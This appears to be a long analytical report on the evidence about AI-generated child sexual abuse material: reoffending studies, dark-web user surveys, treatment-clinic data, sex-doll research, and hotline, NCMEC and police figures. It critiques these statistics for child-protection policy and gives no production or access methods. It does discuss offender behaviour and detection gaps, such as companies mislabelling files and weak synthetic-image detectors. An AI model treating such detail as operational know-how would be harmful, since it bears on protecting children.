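Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people are convicted in a year, of whom 120 are dual offenders and 880 are image-only. At Baskurt and colleagues' rates, about 11 of the dual offenders and 5 of the image-only offenders would have a new contact offence on record after five years, or 1.6% of the total. If another 4,000 people were convicted over AI CSAM, all image-only, about 22 of them would also have one. The overall rate would fall by half, to 0.8%, while the number of people with a new contact offence would more than double, from about 16 to 38.

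Both figures would be accurate, but neither would show how AI CSAM had affected children, because the additional 22 people might have committed the same offences without it.

Baskurt and colleagues' recorded rate of 1.5% over about five years is only about 0.3% a year, compared with the 2% a year that the earlier worked example assumed for contact offending by existing users. At the lower rate, 30 of 10,000 existing users would commit a contact offence each year, and cutting that number by a quarter would prevent about eight people from offending. A rise of 0.04 percentage points in the rate among the 20,000 entrants would cancel the benefit, compared with 0.25 points in the original example. If existing users seldom abuse children, there is little abuse for synthetic images to prevent. The true rate could still be close to 2%, but only if the records captured about one offender in seven.

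It is uncertain whether people who start using CSAM because AI makes it easier to get would resemble today's image-only offenders. Existing users accepted some effort and risk to get real CSAM, so new users may have a weaker sexual interest in children and pose less danger. But some may have held back because they lacked skill or patience, and they could be more impulsive than existing users. Baskurt, O'Donaghy and Babchishin suggest that easier online access may attract a more varied group and make image-only and dual offenders less distinct. Their sample dates from 2005 to 2013, so they could not test this for AI CSAM.

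The existing research covers some groups likely to start viewing abuse material especially poorly. The average age in its samples was generally in the forties. Baskurt and colleagues found only one study of reoffending by juveniles, in which one of the 54 participants committed another sexual offence. D'Urso and Giuliani found only one study comparing female offenders, in which the type of first offence did not independently predict later police contact.

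Risk tools would also need retesting. Public Safety Canada's *Internet Sexual Offenders*, a summary of the 2011 meta-analysis, warned that most tools of the time assumed a real, identifiable victim and could not be applied to people whose only offences involved virtual images. CPORT avoids that problem, but two of its seven items depend on what someone has collected. A collection of real CSAM partly reflects what was available, whereas a person who generates images can choose exactly what to make, so the same score might indicate a different level of risk.

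## Anonymous surveys of people who use abuse images, dolls and fiction

Most people who use CSAM never come to the attention of the police. German police recorded 4,804 cases of distributing, obtaining or possessing CSAM in 2014, whereas 2.4% of men in a German survey said they had used it, which would be about 825,000 men nationally (Kuhle, Schlinzig and colleagues, 2016, *The Association of Sexual Preference and Dynamic Risk Factors*). The police figure covers one year and the survey figure covers any past use, but that difference can't explain the whole gap. Anonymous surveys can reach people whom court records miss, although nobody can check their answers.

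People the police have caught seem to differ from those they haven't. Forensic Magazine's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Often Associated with Other Forms of Violence* describes a study of 2,384 people looking for CSAM on the dark web. Those who had faced a charge for a sexual offence were more likely than the others to have committed other violent crimes, to be in contact with children, or to have tried to lure children into contact. Part of this difference is circular, since the charge may have been for approaching a child. *Using survey data from offenders on the Dark Web*, based on 3,782 respondents, also warns that samples of convicted offenders may hide differences within the wider population of users.

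### People searching on the dark web

In 2021 Protect Children recruited respondents while they were searching for CSAM, as it did for its later survey. Its *ReDirection Launch* (2021) reported that nearly 40% of respondents had sought direct contact with children after viewing CSAM, and that 60% feared their use might lead them to sexual acts against children. The accompanying report, *CSAM Users in the Dark Web*, gives figures for 5,171 respondents, of whom 44% said that viewing had made them think of seeking contact and 37% said they had sought it.

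In *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online*, Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues (2022) analysed part of the same data in detail. Between May and October 2021, 108,330 people opened the questionnaire, 9,282 began it and 4,044 submitted it. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped a relevant question or did not report using CSAM. That left 1,546 people (1.4% of those who opened the questionnaire), of whom 42% had sought contact with children online and 58% had felt afraid that viewing CSAM might lead to sexual acts.

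Respondents had chosen a survey called "Help us to help you" over another called "No need for help", so users who were worried about themselves are likely to be over-represented. This would raise the share who reported fear, and might also raise the share who admitted seeking contact, if that was what worried them. Insoll and colleagues point out that other respondents may have concealed having sought contact because they feared discovery.

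Respondents answered on a five-point scale, and the headline figures count everyone who chose any point above the lowest. Almost half of the 42% who reported seeking contact said they had done so "rarely", and 23% of the whole sample reported doing so at least monthly. The question did not define contact or ask about its purpose, so the answers could cover grooming, blackmail or a conversation that went no further. The question about fear covered sexual acts against "a child or another human", although the 2021 announcement implied that it covered only acts against children.

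Insoll and colleagues also did not ask respondents their age. About a third had first seen abuse images or other illegal violent material at 13 or younger, and another third at 14 to 17. Some may still have been minors when they answered, in which case the children they had contacted could have been near their own age.

### More frequent use and contact with children

The finding that opponents of AI CSAM cite most often is that heavier users sought contact more. The figures have an odd shape, however.

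| How often respondents viewed the material | Number | Had sought contact with a child online |
|---|---|---|
| Occasionally | 712 | 23% |
| Once a month | 239 | 58% |
| Several times a month | 253 | 57% |
| Weekly | 182 | 56% |
| Daily | 160 | 61% |

The share of users who had sought contact with a child more than doubles between occasional and monthly use, then hardly changes, even though daily users view the material about thirty times as often as monthly users. Daily users were still more likely than the others to have sought contact, even after Insoll and colleagues adjusted for the other survey answers. But if each viewing made a person slightly more likely to contact a child, we would expect the share to rise more steadily.

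Becker and Murphy's model of habits, extended to contact with children, implies that the risk should build up over years of use. Among people who had been searching for up to four weeks, 29% had sought contact, compared with about 52% of those who had been searching for between one month and a year, 41% at two years and 47% at five years or more. People with a longer history had also had more time to contact a child at least once, so the lack of a rise after the first months counts somewhat against the risk building up. This evidence is not decisive, because the survey may have missed the most dangerous long-term users if they had gone to prison or moved to closed groups.

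Whether respondents had told anyone about their use was one of the strongest predictors of having sought contact with a child. Among those who had never told anyone or thought of doing so, 24% had sought contact, compared with 60% of those who had told someone close to them and 67% of those who had told someone anonymously. After adjustment, having told someone predicted contact-seeking better than weekly use did. The link probably exists because people who have done something worse have more reason to confide, or because people willing to admit one secret in a questionnaire are willing to admit another, not because confiding makes people approach children. The same two explanations could account for much of the link between frequent use and contact-seeking.

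Careless or mocking answers could exaggerate the difference between daily and occasional users. If a tenth of the 1,546 respondents had answered at random, about 31 of them would fall into each of the five frequency categories, making up 19% of daily users but only 4% of occasional ones. Four in five of these respondents would appear to have sought contact, because only one of the five possible answers was "never". They would raise the overall share who appeared to have sought contact only from about 38% to 42%, but they would make daily users seem more likely to have done so than occasional users even if there were no real difference.

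Most importantly, the survey did not measure what respondents did before they viewed CSAM. The researchers asked how often they had sought contact after viewing, so a man who had been approaching children for years before he saw his first image would count in the 42%. The answers establish that many users of CSAM also approach children, which is a good reason for police and platforms to take image offences seriously, but not how many would have done so without the images. *Child Sexual Abuse Material Users on the Darknet* (Lätth, Joleby and colleagues, 2025) points to hypersexuality, meaning intense sexual urges that are hard to control, as one possible common cause. Among 160 users, most of them never convicted, those with stronger signs of hypersexuality spent more time viewing. The correlation was modest, about 0.3, but such urges could plausibly increase both viewing and attempts to reach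 a child.

The fear reported by 58% of respondents is a weaker guide to behaviour. People who felt depressed, anxious or guilty before viewing were more afraid of what they might do than those who felt optimistic, but after adjustment they were no more likely to have sought contact. The question seems to at least partly measure distress. The answers are useful to a treatment service, which needs to know who might accept help, but they do not predict abuse.

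Contact with other users is more relevant to normalisation. Of respondents who were in touch with other users monthly, 72% had sought contact with a child, compared with 34% of those who had never been in touch with other users and 21% of those who did not want to be. However, the figure was only 46% among those in touch weekly, and the adjusted effect was small. The pattern could still mean that contact with other users is riskier than solitary use, or that people who intend to approach children look to other users for advice. Insoll and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their data fit the second equally well.

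### Men who asked for help

Criminologists use the German word *Dunkelfeld* ("dark field") for crime that the authorities don't know about. Since 2005, a prevention project based at the Charité hospital in Berlin has used the name for its free, confidential treatment of men who are sexually attracted to children. Because German doctors have a duty of confidentiality, these men can describe past offences without fear that the clinic will report them.

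Kuhle and colleagues analysed 190 of the men, who came forward between 2005 and 2014 after a media campaign. All had a diagnosed sexual interest in prepubescent or early pubescent children, and none was facing charges for a sexual offence against a child. Their self-reported lifetime histories divide as follows.

| | Had sexually abused a child | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Had used CSAM | 71 | 97 |
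| Had never used CSAM | 11 | 11 |

Of the men who had used CSAM, 42% had abused a child, compared with 50% of the 22 men who had never used it. This difference is weak evidence that CSAM substitutes for abuse, because it could easily be due to chance with so few non-users, and the way the men came to the clinic would distort the comparison even in a much larger sample.

A man who is attracted to children but has neither viewed CSAM nor abused a child has less reason to seek treatment, and only 11 of the 190 men fell into this group. The men who had not viewed CSAM therefore included an unusually high share of abusers. This selection bias can make viewing CSAM and abusing children seem unrelated, or make one seem to replace the other, because either is enough to bring a man into the sample.

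The clinic's data are better for comparing men within the sample. Kuhle and colleagues tested which characteristics were associated with offending over a lifetime and in the previous six months. The most consistent was sexual preoccupation, measured by how often a man masturbated to fantasies about minors. It was associated with recent CSAM use, with recent offending of both kinds, and with having committed both kinds over a lifetime. If sexual release reliably made offending less likely, one would expect men who masturbated more often to these fantasies to offend less. The result does not refute catharsis, because a strong sexual interest could cause both frequent masturbation and frequent offending, but it suggests that any cathartic effect is too weak to offset that interest.

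Attitudes that excuse abuse, by contrast, were not significantly related to offending. This is weak evidence against the theory that images lead to abuse by making it seem acceptable. However, men who volunteer for treatment already see their behaviour as a problem, so the sample may include few who hold such attitudes strongly.

In the six months before assessment, 44 of the 190 men (23%) had both used CSAM and sexually abused a child. The definition of abuse included sexual acts in a child's presence as well as physical contact. Even so, the rate is far above the 0.6% of convicted image-only offenders who had a new contact offence on record after five years. The two groups are very different. Many of the men in Berlin had abused children before and all had come forward for help, whereas the convicted men knew that the police were watching them. Each rate therefore means little without a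 description of the group it refers to.

The project has since begun helping adolescents too. Westfal (2025), in *Adolescents in the Dunkelfeld*, found that about half of 117 minors who sought help over CSAM reported a sexual preference for children. The others presumably viewed it for some other reason.

### Surveys of the general population

A survey of the general population avoids the bias of clinical samples because it includes people who have never offended. The German survey behind the 2.4% figure, by Dombert and colleagues, questioned 8,718 men online. Of these, 1.7% said they had used CSAM but had never had sexual contact with a prepubescent child, 0.8% reported such contact but no CSAM use, and 0.7% reported both.

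On these figures, 29% of CSAM users had committed a contact offence, compared with 0.8% of other men. The association was missing in the clinic but is very strong in the population. This must be mostly because men who are sexually interested in children are much more likely than others to use CSAM and to commit contact offences. To isolate the effect of the images, researchers would have to compare users and non-users with the same degree of interest. The clinic's sample comes closest to this, but it is biased in other ways. Dombert and colleagues' figures also set a limit on how much images could reduce or increase contact offending, because more than half of the men who had committed a contact offence said they had never used CSAM.

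Salter, Woodlock and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,945 men for *Identifying and understanding child sexual offending behaviours and attitudes among Australian men*. Some sexual feelings towards people under 18 were reported by 15.1% of the men, 9.4% reported committing some sexual offence against a child, online or in person, and 4.9% reported both. So about two-thirds of the men with such feelings reported no offence, and almost half of those who reported an offence reported no such feelings.

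These rates are much higher than the German ones, largely because the Australian survey used broader definitions. Dombert and colleagues asked about prepubescent children, while the Australian survey covered anyone under 18 and counted sexual conversations online as well as images and physical contact. Careless answers also distort estimates more when a behaviour is rare. If 3% of the Australian men had answered at random, nearly all of them would have said yes to at least one of several questions about offending, accounting for almost 3 of the 9.4 percentage points.

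The Australian survey still gives the best indication of how many people AI CSAM might draw in. Men who reported sexual feelings towards children but no offence made up about 10% of the sample, which corresponds to roughly a million Australian men. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that synthetic images might wear down the restraint of such men. If 2% of them started using AI CSAM, there would be about 20,000 new users. Others could come from outside this group, since some men in the survey had offended without reporting any sexual interest in children.

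### Child-like sex dolls

None of these surveys covered material that involves no real child. The closest earlier example is the child-like sex doll, which manufacturers have sold online for more than a decade. Britain bans importing the dolls, and Australia has banned possessing them since 2019. Supporters and opponents of these bans have made much the same arguments that people now make about synthetic images.

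*Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* (2022), by the psychologists Craig Harper and Rebecca Lievesley, was the first study to compare owners with non-owners. They gave the same anonymous questionnaire to 85 owners and 120 non-owners. Everyone in both groups was sexually attracted to children, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the population surveys.

The results were mixed. Doll owners were less preoccupied with sex than non-owners and reported less arousal when they read hypothetical descriptions of abuse. But they were more likely to treat other people as sexual objects, and they expected to enjoy sexual contact with a child more than non-owners did. It is uncertain which of these differences matters most for offending. Kuhle and colleagues found that preoccupation was associated with recent offending but attitudes were not, which would make owners' lower preoccupation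 the more important difference. However, they measured preoccupation and attitudes differently and studied a different population.

A second study by Harper, Lievesley and Wanless compared 158 owners of sex dolls in general with 135 non-owners. Owners again reported less inclination towards sexual aggression, but were more likely to see women as unknowable and the world as dangerous. The repeated pattern makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but does not show that the dolls caused the difference, because people who buy dolls may already have differed from other people.

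An invented example shows how large this problem could be. Of 1,000 people attracted to children, half have decided never to offend and have a 2% risk of doing so, while the other half are wavering and have a 10% risk. Owning a doll does not change anyone's risk. If 40% of the determined group buy one to help them avoid offending, and 10% of the wavering group buy one, there will be 250 owners with an average risk of 3.6% and 750 non-owners with an average risk of 6.8%. In a survey, owners would appear about half as likely to offend as non-owners, entirely because of who chose to buy the dolls.

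The bias could equally be in the opposite direction. Dolls are expensive, hard to hide and illegal in several countries, so buyers may be the people with the strongest interest, which could make a real benefit look like harm. The higher expected enjoyment among owners fits this explanation, but it also fits the possibility that using a doll rehearses abuse and makes it more appealing. Harper and Lievesley questioned each person only once, so they could not tell whether these attitudes came before or after the purchase.

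Owners also had a motive to present themselves well, even in an anonymous survey, because they knew politicians wanted to ban the dolls. A stronger study would survey buyers before delivery and again a year later, and compare them with people who wanted a doll but did not get one.

British prosecutions suggest that some owners use dolls in addition to real CSAM. In 2017 the authorities reported that six of the first seven people charged with importing child-like dolls also faced allegations involving abuse images. Seven is a small sample, and investigators may have prioritised importers they already suspected of other offences. But if the six men were guilty, they had not replaced abuse images with dolls.

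Even a clear result for dolls would apply only loosely to AI CSAM. A doll is expensive and stays the same, whereas an image generator offers endless variety at almost no cost. If a doll replaces anything, it is probably physical contact, while a synthetic image is more likely to replace another image. Much AI CSAM also depicts identifiable children, which most dolls do not.

### Drawn and written material

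Drawings, comics and stories about sex with children resemble AI-generated material more closely in some respects. They are cheap, varied and private, and people can produce them without involving a child. *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, a 2023 review by Lievesley, Harper and colleagues, found little direct evidence on whether such material makes offending more or less likely. About a decade earlier, Copenhagen's Sexological Clinic had examined a similar question for Denmark's justice ministry and found no evidence that cartoons and drawings alone lead people to abuse children. With so few studies to draw on, neither review could rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

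Users often describe such material as helpful, as most respondents did in the survey that Moen and Sterri cite. People can report accurately whether something relieves a feeling, but they are much less able to judge what they would have done without it. A man who has never offended may credit his drawings for his restraint when the real reason is his conscience.

The availability of drawings and stories also complicates the case for AI CSAM as a substitute. People who can make do with material that involves no child already have it. If they move on to photorealistic AI images, they replace it with material that often derives from real children. Those who rejected drawings because they wanted something real may reject synthetic images for the same reason. Only people who find drawings too unrealistic but synthetic images realistic enough could benefit, and nobody knows how many of them there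 are.

### What users say about AI CSAM

A user could use AI CSAM instead of real material, in addition to it, or as a first step into offending. Protect Children's latest survey is the largest source on these users. It included only adults who said they had answered honestly, which addresses two weaknesses of the 2021 data as far as self-declaration can. According to Soloveva, about three-quarters of respondents were men and three-quarters were under 35, and most described their health and social lives as good.

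Neither Soloveva's slides nor Ofcom's summary gives a figure for how many users replaced real CSAM with AI CSAM, added AI CSAM to it or began with AI CSAM. Of all respondents, 59% had seen CSAM by the age of 18. The 55% who were 25 or older had turned 18 by early 2019, before capable image generators existed. If the 59% applies equally to older and younger respondents, at least about 32% of the sample (0.59 × 55%) had seen CSAM before AI could produce it. Anyone who began with AI CSAM is therefore likely to be among the youngest respondents or those who started later in life.

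People's first exposure to CSAM is not always deliberate. About a quarter of respondents in the new survey said they had first come across it by accident, and 43% of those in the earlier analysis said the same of illegal material in general. Some may be excusing themselves, but if the claim is even partly true, whether people start depends on what they come across as well as on cost, and AI CSAM on mainstream platforms could increase such encounters. Ofcom calls early exposure "a major risk factor". The new survey cannot establish that it is one, because it included only people who went on to look for CSAM, not those who saw it early and never looked again.

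The figures for AI use are not entirely consistent. Besides the 29% of respondents who had viewed AI CSAM and the 10% who had created it, the web page that accompanies Soloveva's slides lists 35% as having done one or both. If all three figures have the same base, only about 4% had done both, so most creators said they had not viewed any. They may have taken "viewing" to mean looking at other people's images. The page also states that half of the 35% had taken part in commissioning AI CSAM or producing it for profit. That would be about 17% of all respondents, well above the 10% who had created any, so many of them must have been customers. A market that large is hard to reconcile with the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that makers generally share their work for free. The answers may be exaggerated, or the two organisations may be looking at different places.

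Some respondents who warned of escalation gave reasons. One said that the novelty eventually wears off and the user needs to see "the real thing". Another thought that it encourages unhealthier fantasies and so makes acting on them more likely. These remarks come from people with direct experience, but the researchers selected these few from thousands of answers.

A user who says he has switched to AI imagery may be wrong about what he is viewing. The BBC's *Offenders confused about ethics of AI child sex abuse* notes that people might mislabel or advertise other abuse images as AI-made. Since three in five respondents to the Protect Children survey could not tell AI imagery from real imagery, some users who believe they have given up real CSAM are probably still viewing it. A reliable study of whether AI imagery replaces real CSAM would need records of what people viewed, such as the contents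 of seized devices in date order, as well as their own accounts.

Helpline calls show people at an earlier stage. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation runs Stop It Now, a confidential British helpline for people worried about their own or someone else's sexual behaviour towards children. The BBC describes a woman who called after discovering that her 26-year-old partner was viewing AI images of children. He had told her the images were not serious because they "aren't real", and he later asked for help himself. A teacher called about her 37-year-old partner, and neither of them was sure whether his images were illegal. The charity's Donald Findlater described the belief that the material is acceptable because no child comes to harm as "a dangerous view".

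These calls confirm that some people do justify themselves to others with the excuse that worries Ó Ciardha and colleagues. They do not show how common the excuse is or what these men would have done otherwise. The callers were also people who had doubts, or their partners.

### Beliefs about the law

Uncertainty about the law extends well beyond people who call a helpline. In the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's 2024 survey, 40% of UK adults thought AI CSAM was legal or were unsure. Those who were unsure would respond differently to the threat of punishment than those convinced the images are legal, because they still expect some risk of a penalty.

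In the earlier worked example, a man who knew the law faced an expected punishment of 5 and a full cost of 9, just below his benefit of 10. If he thought there was an even chance the images were legal, his expected punishment would fall to 2.5 and his full cost to 6.5. If he was certain they were legal, his full cost would be 4. Mistaken beliefs could therefore attract people whom the law would have deterred if they had known about it. But the survey covered the general public, not potential users specifically. People tempted by the material have more reason to find out whether it is illegal, and also more reason to believe that it is not.

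The British public is mistaken about a law that is clear. In the United States, whether someone may keep a wholly synthetic image at home is largely unsettled in the courts, so Americans have reason to be unsure.

Correcting a false belief costs less than most ways of preventing crime, and search warnings are an obvious place to do it. In the new Protect Children survey, 34% of respondents remembered seeing such a warning. Many said they had ignored it, but others said it had made them reflect on their behaviour or change it. The survey probably understates the effect of warnings, because it missed anyone who had stopped searching after seeing one. At the end of the questionnaire, more than 2,200 people, equivalent to about 11% of the final sample, clicked through to the self-help programme.

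## Reports, arrests and forum posts since 2023

Hotlines and police forces have been recording AI CSAM since it first appeared in 2023, without relying on offenders' own accounts, and they now find much more of it. Their figures are a poorer guide to the number of offenders, because counts of files, reports and arrests also rise when organisations search harder or change how they keep records.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

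The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, about 260 times as many. AI-generated still images increased later, from 4,512 in the whole of 2025 to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), a newspaper account of the foundation's figures.

The growth looks less steady once 2024 is included. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, a web page of statistics, counts 15,036 AI-generated images and videos over 2024 and 2025, 8,029 of them in 2025. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all still images. The number of images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while the total number of files rose by only 15%. The foundation's analysts think some makers switched from images to video when better video generators appeared. If the second half of 2026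 matches the first, 2026 will have about 12,600 images, nearly three times the 2025 figure but less than twice the 2024 one.

IWF also says that the video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It is one of the few hotlines allowed to search for abuse material instead of waiting for reports, so spending more time on one forum can change the annual figure. Files also arrive in batches, and the 8,029 found in 2025 came from 491 reports, an average of about 16 each.

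Of the AI videos, 65% were in the most severe British legal category, compared with 43% of other illegal videos. The foundation infers that offenders are increasingly using AI to make extreme material, but there were only 13 AI videos from 2024 to compare, too few to establish a trend. The difference is smaller for still images. Over the two years, 33% of AI images were in the most severe category, compared with about 23% of other images (the web page appears to swap its labels for images and videos), and 47% of AI images were in the least severe.

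AI CSAM is still a small share of what the foundation handles. The share also appears small at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house to which online companies must report abuse material. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. Even if all of them had arrived in 2025, they would have been only about 1% of the 14.6 million files staff labelled that year. The true share is higher if staff mistook convincing synthetic images for photographs.

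### The 8,400% rise in AI-related reports

In November 2026, the child-safety institute Childlight published its *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026). It calculated that reports to NCMEC connected to generative AI had risen by more than 8,400%, from 4,700 in 2023 to over 400,000 in 2025. News coverage such as IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) linked the rise to fake images of children. The arithmetic is correct, but few of the reports to NCMEC establish that anyone made such an image.

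The starting figure of 4,700 reports is unusually low. It comes from 2023, when companies mostly had no standard way to record the use of AI. NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports that January but gave companies no option to mark a file as AI-generated until October. Measured from 2024, when there were 67,000 reports, the rise is about 500%, which is still large for one year but a small fraction of the headline figure.

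The definition is also very broad. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box. Companies tick it for a newly generated image, a written request that produced nothing, an attempt to upload an existing abuse image to an AI service, and old CSAM found in the data used to train a model. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the 2025 reports, excluding Amazon's, as follows.

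| What the report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| A user altering or otherwise engaging with a CSAM file through AI, with no written prompt included | Over 145,000 |
| A user attempting to generate AI CSAM | Over 30,000 |
| CSAM that a company found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | Over 3,000 |
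| AI's role unknown | Over 133,000 |

These categories add up to about 330,000, not 400,000. AI's role is probably unknown in the remaining reports too, because Childlight puts that group at more than 200,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). On Childlight's figures, then, AI's role is unknown in about half of the reports, and fewer than 2% definitely concern someone who generated or possessed AI CSAM.

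NCMEC prefers a wider count that combines three rows of the table into 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI CSAM. This is a reasonable measure of misuse, since someone who uploads an abuse image to an AI service already possesses it. But four-fifths of those reports are in the first row, which does not distinguish altering a file from using it with an AI tool in some other way.

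The growth rate depends heavily on which category of reports is counted. NCMEC has not broken down the 4,700 reports from 2023. If all of them concerned people generating or possessing AI CSAM, reports of that kind would have risen by about 50% by 2025. If all of them belonged to NCMEC's wider category, the rise would be about 3,800%. Both are minimum estimates of growth in reports, because some of the 2023 reports must have concerned other things, but neither separates a change in offending from a change in reporting.

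### Reports from companies scanning training data

NCMEC's full total for 2025 was 1.5 million reports, and training data accounts for about three-quarters of them. Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports after scanning images and videos that it had collected from the public web to train its models. Its staff later reviewed these reports and found that 99.6% were false alarms, which Amazon withdrew. They confirmed the other 4,376 as CSAM. Childlight appears to have excluded Amazon's reports, since subtracting them from NCMEC's total leaves about 400,000, the number Childlight uses. Training data accounts for about 3% of those 400,000.

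In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline saying that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. As Pfefferkorn points out, that total included 380,000 reports from Amazon, none of which concerned AI-generated material. The error lasted for half a year, and a press release in the US Senate for a bill on AI training data cited the article.

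OpenAI filed about 75,000 of the other 105,000 reports in those six months. A count that depends so heavily on one or two companies can jump when one of them starts scanning uploads or changes its reporting threshold, even if offending has not increased. Changes in the law can also raise the count. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, mainly because a law passed in between made such reports compulsory.

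Companies also miss a great deal of AI CSAM. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified 158,000. Their file labels therefore greatly understate how much AI CSAM they have found, even though the number of reports overstates it.

Childlight itself warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge, and Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026) repeats the warning. Childlight recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two. Separating them would also help researchers study substitution, because images of invented children and new images made from images of a known victim's abuse are likely to appeal to different people.

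### Files and offenders

Even a perfect count of files would be a poor guide to how many people made them. *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* (Rackham, 2025), an article by a Greater Manchester Police press officer, reports that Hugh Nelson, the Bolton man who sold abuse images made from photographs of real children, made 1,807 images. Four people who each made that many could have produced all 6,310 images that the IWF found in the first half of 2026. The increase over the whole of 2025 was 1,798 images, slightly fewer than Nelson made.

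The number of files analysts find equals the number of makers, times the files each one makes, times the share analysts discover. Suppose 1,000 people make 50 images each and analysts find a tenth of them, or 5,000. The next year, 800 people make 200 images each and analysts again find a tenth, or 16,000. The count has more than tripled, although the number of makers fell by a fifth.

The count can also miss an increase in offenders. If 10,000 people who had never offended each made a few images at home and shared none, the number of offenders in the example would rise more than tenfold, but the hotline would find nothing new. Hotline figures are therefore least informative about how many people start offending, which largely determined whether total offending rose or fell in the earlier worked examples.

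A small number of prolific makers may supply a large share of the material in circulation, while a much larger number of casual users may make files that analysts rarely see. The IWF says many of the files its analysts see come from people who worked with great attention to detail, using methods that can take months to master, which is consistent with this pattern.

### What users write on forums

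Forum posts provide some evidence of users' motives, which counts of files cannot. In 2024, Deanna Davy and Sam Lundrigan of Anglia Ruskin University published a study of dark web forum posts about AI CSAM. They found users teaching themselves and one another, praising skilled makers, hoping the tools would become easier to use, and discussing their desire for more extreme material. Many used real CSAM they already had while learning to make synthetic images.

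This last finding suggests that many early users of AI CSAM were already using real CSAM and continued to use it. It is also some evidence against the prediction by Steel and colleagues that long-standing offenders would keep to older technologies. But most members of such forums are existing users, so a study of forums would find few newcomers even if there were many elsewhere.

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation have since read posts by users interested in making images of children they know. Users also worry about being traced, and some forums ban members who take risks that others consider careless. As Becker's model would predict, fear of punishment evidently still affects what these users do, even though they have a cheaper way to obtain images.

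Forums are a biased source. A few enthusiasts can write most of the posts, and members have reasons to boast. People who have switched entirely to generating images by themselves also tend to be missing from forums, as they are from the Finnish surveys. Forum research can document approval and encouragement, which normalisation requires, but not how many people they influence.

A better test would follow individual accounts over time. Researchers could record how often members asked for real CSAM before and after they first posted about synthetic images, and compare these members with others who joined at the same time but never took up AI. A fall in requests would be some evidence of substitution, although members could have found real CSAM elsewhere.

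### Operation Cumberland and the Nelson case

Operation Cumberland, the largest known operation against AI CSAM, targeted the paid platform run from Denmark. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that Europol supported authorities from 19 countries, who had identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests by February 2025. The group distributed wholly AI-generated CSAM, and Europol said the lack of national laws on such material made the investigation "exceptionally challenging". This may partly explain why police had arrested fewer than one in ten of the suspects by then.

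These totals show that one supplier can attract a few hundred users across many countries. To use them as evidence about substitution or escalation, researchers would need to know how many suspects also held real CSAM, how many had committed a contact offence, and which came first.

Even that breakdown could mislead, because police often find AI CSAM on devices they seized for another reason. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 AI CSAM users also have real CSAM, and that police catch 10% of those 300 but only 1% of the other 700. They would arrest 30 people with both kinds of material and seven with AI CSAM alone. About four-fifths of those arrested would have real CSAM, compared with 30% of all users. This problem affects Cumberland less, because police started from users of a platform for synthetic material, so a study of its 273 suspects would be more useful than one of ordinary arrests.

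Rackham describes AI cases as still "the outlier" in police work on abuse images. Before the Nelson case, Greater Manchester Police had not encountered the kind of software Nelson used. The National Crime Agency found him while looking for offenders who used AI, and police identified him through his customers' payments. He had no previous experience in graphic design or illustration.

Nelson's customers are more relevant to contact offending than Nelson himself. They lived in many countries, and most were the fathers, uncles, family friends or neighbours of the children in the photographs they sent. They already had the access to a child that a contact offence requires, which most people who look at abuse images may not have. NCMEC similarly says that, among the more than 275 children it knows offenders depicted in AI CSAM in 2024 and 2025, the offender in many cases was someone in the child's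 life with direct access to them.

Both groups are unrepresentative. Someone who commissions a picture of a particular child needs a photograph of that child, which relatives and neighbours can easily get. Investigators can also identify a victim more easily when the offender knows the child. The cases still show that some users of AI CSAM have access to children. They do not show whether a father who ordered such an image did so instead of abusing his child, before abusing the child or as well as doing so. The distinction makes little difference to police at first, because they need to check that the child is safe in each case.

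### Time lost to synthetic images

Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that synthetic images also take up police time. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, investigators could leave abused children unprotected by spending time searching for a child who does not exist, or by dismissing a photograph of real abuse as synthetic.

Suppose a police unit can investigate 500 cases of unidentified children a year, and it receives 500 real cases plus 100 synthetic ones that nobody can tell apart from them without a full investigation. If the unit takes the 600 cases in random order, it will reach about 417 of the real children and miss 83. With five synthetic cases instead of 100, it would miss about five. The harm therefore depends on how many synthetic images reach a full investigation, not on how many exist.

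That number could be larger than AI CSAM's small share of all files suggests. Most abuse images circulate as copies, and NCMEC's software recognises files that staff have already labelled. In 2025 only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC were unique. A newly generated image matches nothing on record, so a person has to look at it. Synthetic images should therefore take up more of analysts' time than their share of files suggests.

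Software that recognises synthetic images would help. Rackham reports mixed results from a national British pilot that tried several detection tools on finished cases, and says investigators still rely on checking details such as shadows by eye. An investigation does not always end when police establish that an image is synthetic. Nelson's pictures looked like cartoons but were made from photographs of real children, whom police then had to find. His chat records made this possible.

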